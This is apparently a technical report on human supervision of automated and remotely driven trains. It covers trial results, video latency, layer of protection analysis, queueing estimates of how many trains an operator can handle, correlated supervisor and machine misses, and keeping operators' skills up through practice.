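One remote driver nearly passed a red signal. The driver had braked slightly for an unexpected yellow signal, but later said they had not consciously registered it. At the next signal the driver hesitated between yellow and red, decided it was yellow and announced this to the staff on board. The safety driver then stopped the train at a safe distance. The cameras made red and yellow hard to distinguish. The driver was also tired and had begun to drive less cautiously after a compliment from the test leader. In another case, a safety driver intervened because the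 remote driver had not recognised a flashing yellow signal. A human error probability can't be calculated from these two cases, because the study doesn't count the signals drivers approached.

The video normally reached the control centre in 150–200 milliseconds, during which a train at 125 km/h travels 5–7 m. The delay occasionally rose to 1.2 seconds, in which a train at that speed travels 42 m. The train braked automatically if the connection failed for more than two seconds. A music festival with 17,500 visitors near the line overloaded the mobile network so much that remote driving was impossible. A requirement for a remote operator therefore has to cover the network too.

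In the remote supervision trial, the train drove itself at GoA2 while a remote driver watched. The software proposed the colour of each signal, and the driver confirmed or corrected it on a keypad. *Results of remotely monitored stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software could reliably interpret a signal only 30–40 m before the train passed it. At 125 km/h, this left drivers about one second to check the proposal, enter the correct colour and any number, specify whether either was flashing, and confirm, which they generally could not do.

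The researchers suggest using better cameras or slowing to 80–100 km/h. Slowing down would help little, because 35 m still gives the driver only 1.6 seconds at 80 km/h. If a correction takes five seconds at 125 km/h, the software would have to interpret the signal from about 174 m away.

Only two drivers took part, both very familiar with the system, and all runs were in daylight and good weather. They noticed little difference between driving and supervising, though one was more easily distracted when supervising. They were hesitant to supervise remotely when the train was running close to its safety limits. One driver braked for a red signal because the automation had not yet done so, so nobody can know whether it would have braked in time.

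In the fully automatic (GoA4) trial, the remote driver served as a fallback. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the driver could interrupt an automatic run, stop the train, switch to remote driving and continue. The driver could also switch to remote driving and continue after the train had stopped itself because it no longer met the conditions for automatic running.

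The results do not show how reliable this fallback is. The researchers do not report how many takeovers there were or how long they took, and they did not stage breakdowns or emergencies. The safety driver on board also dealt with some of the problems that did occur, for example by moving the train when it lost track of its position or failed to restart at a station.

In the trial, the software consistently detected people up to about 50 m away with the cameras used on the moving train, which is far enough to stop from 34 km/h. At 80 km/h, the train needs 247 m to stop, so only a person watching the track could detect someone early enough. The supervisor would then be doing the main job of detection rather than checking the software's work.

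### Time, credit and the number of vehicles

The American nuclear standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum time that designers must allow for an operator action before they can count on it in a safety analysis. This includes time for diagnosis and for operating the controls. If the standard required 20 minutes for diagnosis and one minute for each of five switches, designers could count on the action only after 25 minutes. If the plant needed it after 15, they would have to automate it or change the design. German nuclear rules are simpler and generally require that plants need no manual safety actions for the first 30 minutes.

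A minimum response time protects crews from impossible deadlines but does not guarantee that they will act correctly. Process plants therefore also limit how much an operator's response can reduce the calculated risk. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) lists a typical probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. Analysts commonly use this value as a limit, so they assume that operators, however well trained, will fail to take the right action in time for at least one alarm in ten. Safety integrity level 1, the lowest level, requires a PFD below 0.1, so an operator's response at this limit does not meet it.

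The value belongs to a method called layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of a fault by the PFD of each safeguard. If a control system fails once in ten years, the operator's PFD is 0.1 and a relief valve's is 0.01, an accident should happen once in 10,000 years. But suppose that half of the control failures come from a sensor that also triggers the alarm. The operator then gets no warning in those cases, so the PFD for the response is

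0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

and the accident becomes about five times as likely, or once in 1,800 years. A limit of 0.1 is cautious only if the alarm still works when the control system fails.

For remote operation, a regulator may also want to limit the number of vehicles per operator. Naumann and colleagues describe a design in which one person supervises a fleet of freight trains and hands any train with a problem to a colleague at a separate desk. In *Tele-Tf*, Mühl, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues (2026) asked six train drivers and four signallers to design an attractive remote driving job. The participants preferred to combine both roles, monitor a train only when the system asked, control one train at a time and take over only when the train was standing still. Several operators would share the trains in an area.

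Neither design shows how many trains an operator can handle safely. Mühl and colleagues measured how attractive the job would be, and recommend testing the size of the area and the length of shifts in a simulator. Engineers can make an initial estimate from how often trains call for help and how long each call takes. Suppose that each train calls once in 20 hours and that a call takes 15 minutes on average. If calls arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives these results:

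| Trains | Operators | Calls that have to wait | Average wait for all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 25% | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 1 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 2, sharing all trains | 10% | 1 minute |

In the last row, two operators share 40 trains. Each is busy for a quarter of the time, the same as one operator supervising 20 trains alone, but the average wait is one minute instead of five because a call waits only when both operators are busy. A limit on trains per operator would treat the two arrangements as equal, so a limit on waiting time is more useful.

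However, calls do not always come at random. If a power failure stopped all 40 trains at once, two operators would need about five hours to deal with them. Waiting is also safe only if the train has stopped in a suitable place. Extra staff for such cases reduce the savings from automation. Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) notes that remote driving can require extra staff even in simpler operations.

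### When the supervisor and the machine miss the same event

Suppose that a machine fails once in 100 demands and that its supervisor misses one of these failures in 10. If their errors are independent, both fail in

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one demand in 1,000. But if the same conditions mislead both, the supervisor may miss half of the machine's failures. The result is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one demand in 200.

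The supervisor might still appear to miss only 10% of events in a test. The next table shows how this can happen with 10,000 obstacles, 1,000 of them in fog.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed by the machine | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Supervisor's miss rate | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Missed by both | 0.5 | 49.5 | 50 |

The supervisor misses 10% of all obstacles but 50% of those that the machine misses, because most of the machine's misses happen in fog. The calculation assumes that the two make their errors independently within each type of weather. If they tended to miss the same obstacles in fog, the 50% figure would be higher.

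A requirement should therefore limit how often the supervisor misses the machine's own failures. Showing with 95% confidence that this miss rate is no more than 10% requires the supervisor to catch 29 failures in a row. In service, a machine that fails once in 100 demands would take about 2,900 demands to produce that many failures. At one obstacle per 1,000 hours, that is 2.9 million hours. Testers would have to replay recorded failures in a simulator instead, but supervisors there would be expecting something to happen, as the drivers in the ATO-Sense experiments were.

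Improving the machine may also make the supervisor less attentive. If the machine's failure rate falls tenfold, from one in 100 demands to one in 1,000, but the supervisor's miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, the rate at which both fail only halves, from one in 1,000 demands to one in 2,000.

As with redundant detectors, the supervisor's errors depend less on the machine's when the two use different information. A driver in the cab looks through the windscreen, but a remote operator who sees only the train's own video may be misled by the same glare or dirt on the lens as the software. Adding pictures from a trackside camera would reduce this risk.

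### Keeping supervisors competent

A supervisor with good information also needs the skill to use it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, collect evidence that people perform worse without automation after they have become used to it. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of examinations before AI-assisted detection was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the drop.

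Among 126 airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience. Pilots who relied on automation kept their control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Hand-flying practice alone may therefore leave pilots poorly prepared to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. Similarly, a train supervisor would need to practise both driving a train and finding out why it has stopped.

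Some regulators already set minimum amounts of practice:

| Operator | Minimum practice in the United States |
|---|---|
| Airline pilot | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
| Reactor operator | Seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts per quarter |

A reactor operator who works fewer shifts than required must complete 40 hours of supervised work before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year. Shifts and landings are easy to count, but the count does not show whether an operator can detect a particular failure. Regulators may also lack data on how often operators practise. In 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew manually, three years after it had encouraged airlines to let pilots practise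 manual flying.

Gan and Gan use an economic model to explain why an organisation may neglect practice even if it expects skills to fade. A better machine reduces the immediate benefit of human skill, while practice still takes time and money. In their example, an organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with the least informative checker detects 86.8% and 75.0%. These percentages rest on chosen assumptions, not measurements, but they show why a regulator may need to set a minimum for unaided performance instead of letting the company decide how much operators practise.

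The minimum must also allow for the time retraining takes. An operator who loses 10% of a skill each month has 73% of it left after three months. If retraining takes that long to have an effect, the operator must start about 37% above the required level to avoid falling below it.

For remote train drivers, practice could include regular shifts in a real cab. Mühl and colleagues suggest alternating between the two jobs to make remote driving more attractive, and this could also help drivers keep their feel for speed and braking. Europe's Rail's *Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026) reports that trainees in the Dutch project learned the basic controls quickly but still struggled with distances, braking curves and situational awareness. Training needs to concentrate on these. Simulators can add practice with rare faults. In medicine, simulation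 with deliberate practice has taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, although Gan and Gan caution that planned exercises may not cover the variety of routine work.

Unannounced tests can show whether the practice is working. Airport security systems insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and records how many they find. A railway could show a remote operator a recorded failure among genuine calls, as long as the operator's response could not affect a real train. The test must also count unnecessary interventions, since an operator who stops every train would catch every failure. If the operator misses more failures than the safety calculation allows, the railway has to retrain them or stop counting their intervention in the calculation.
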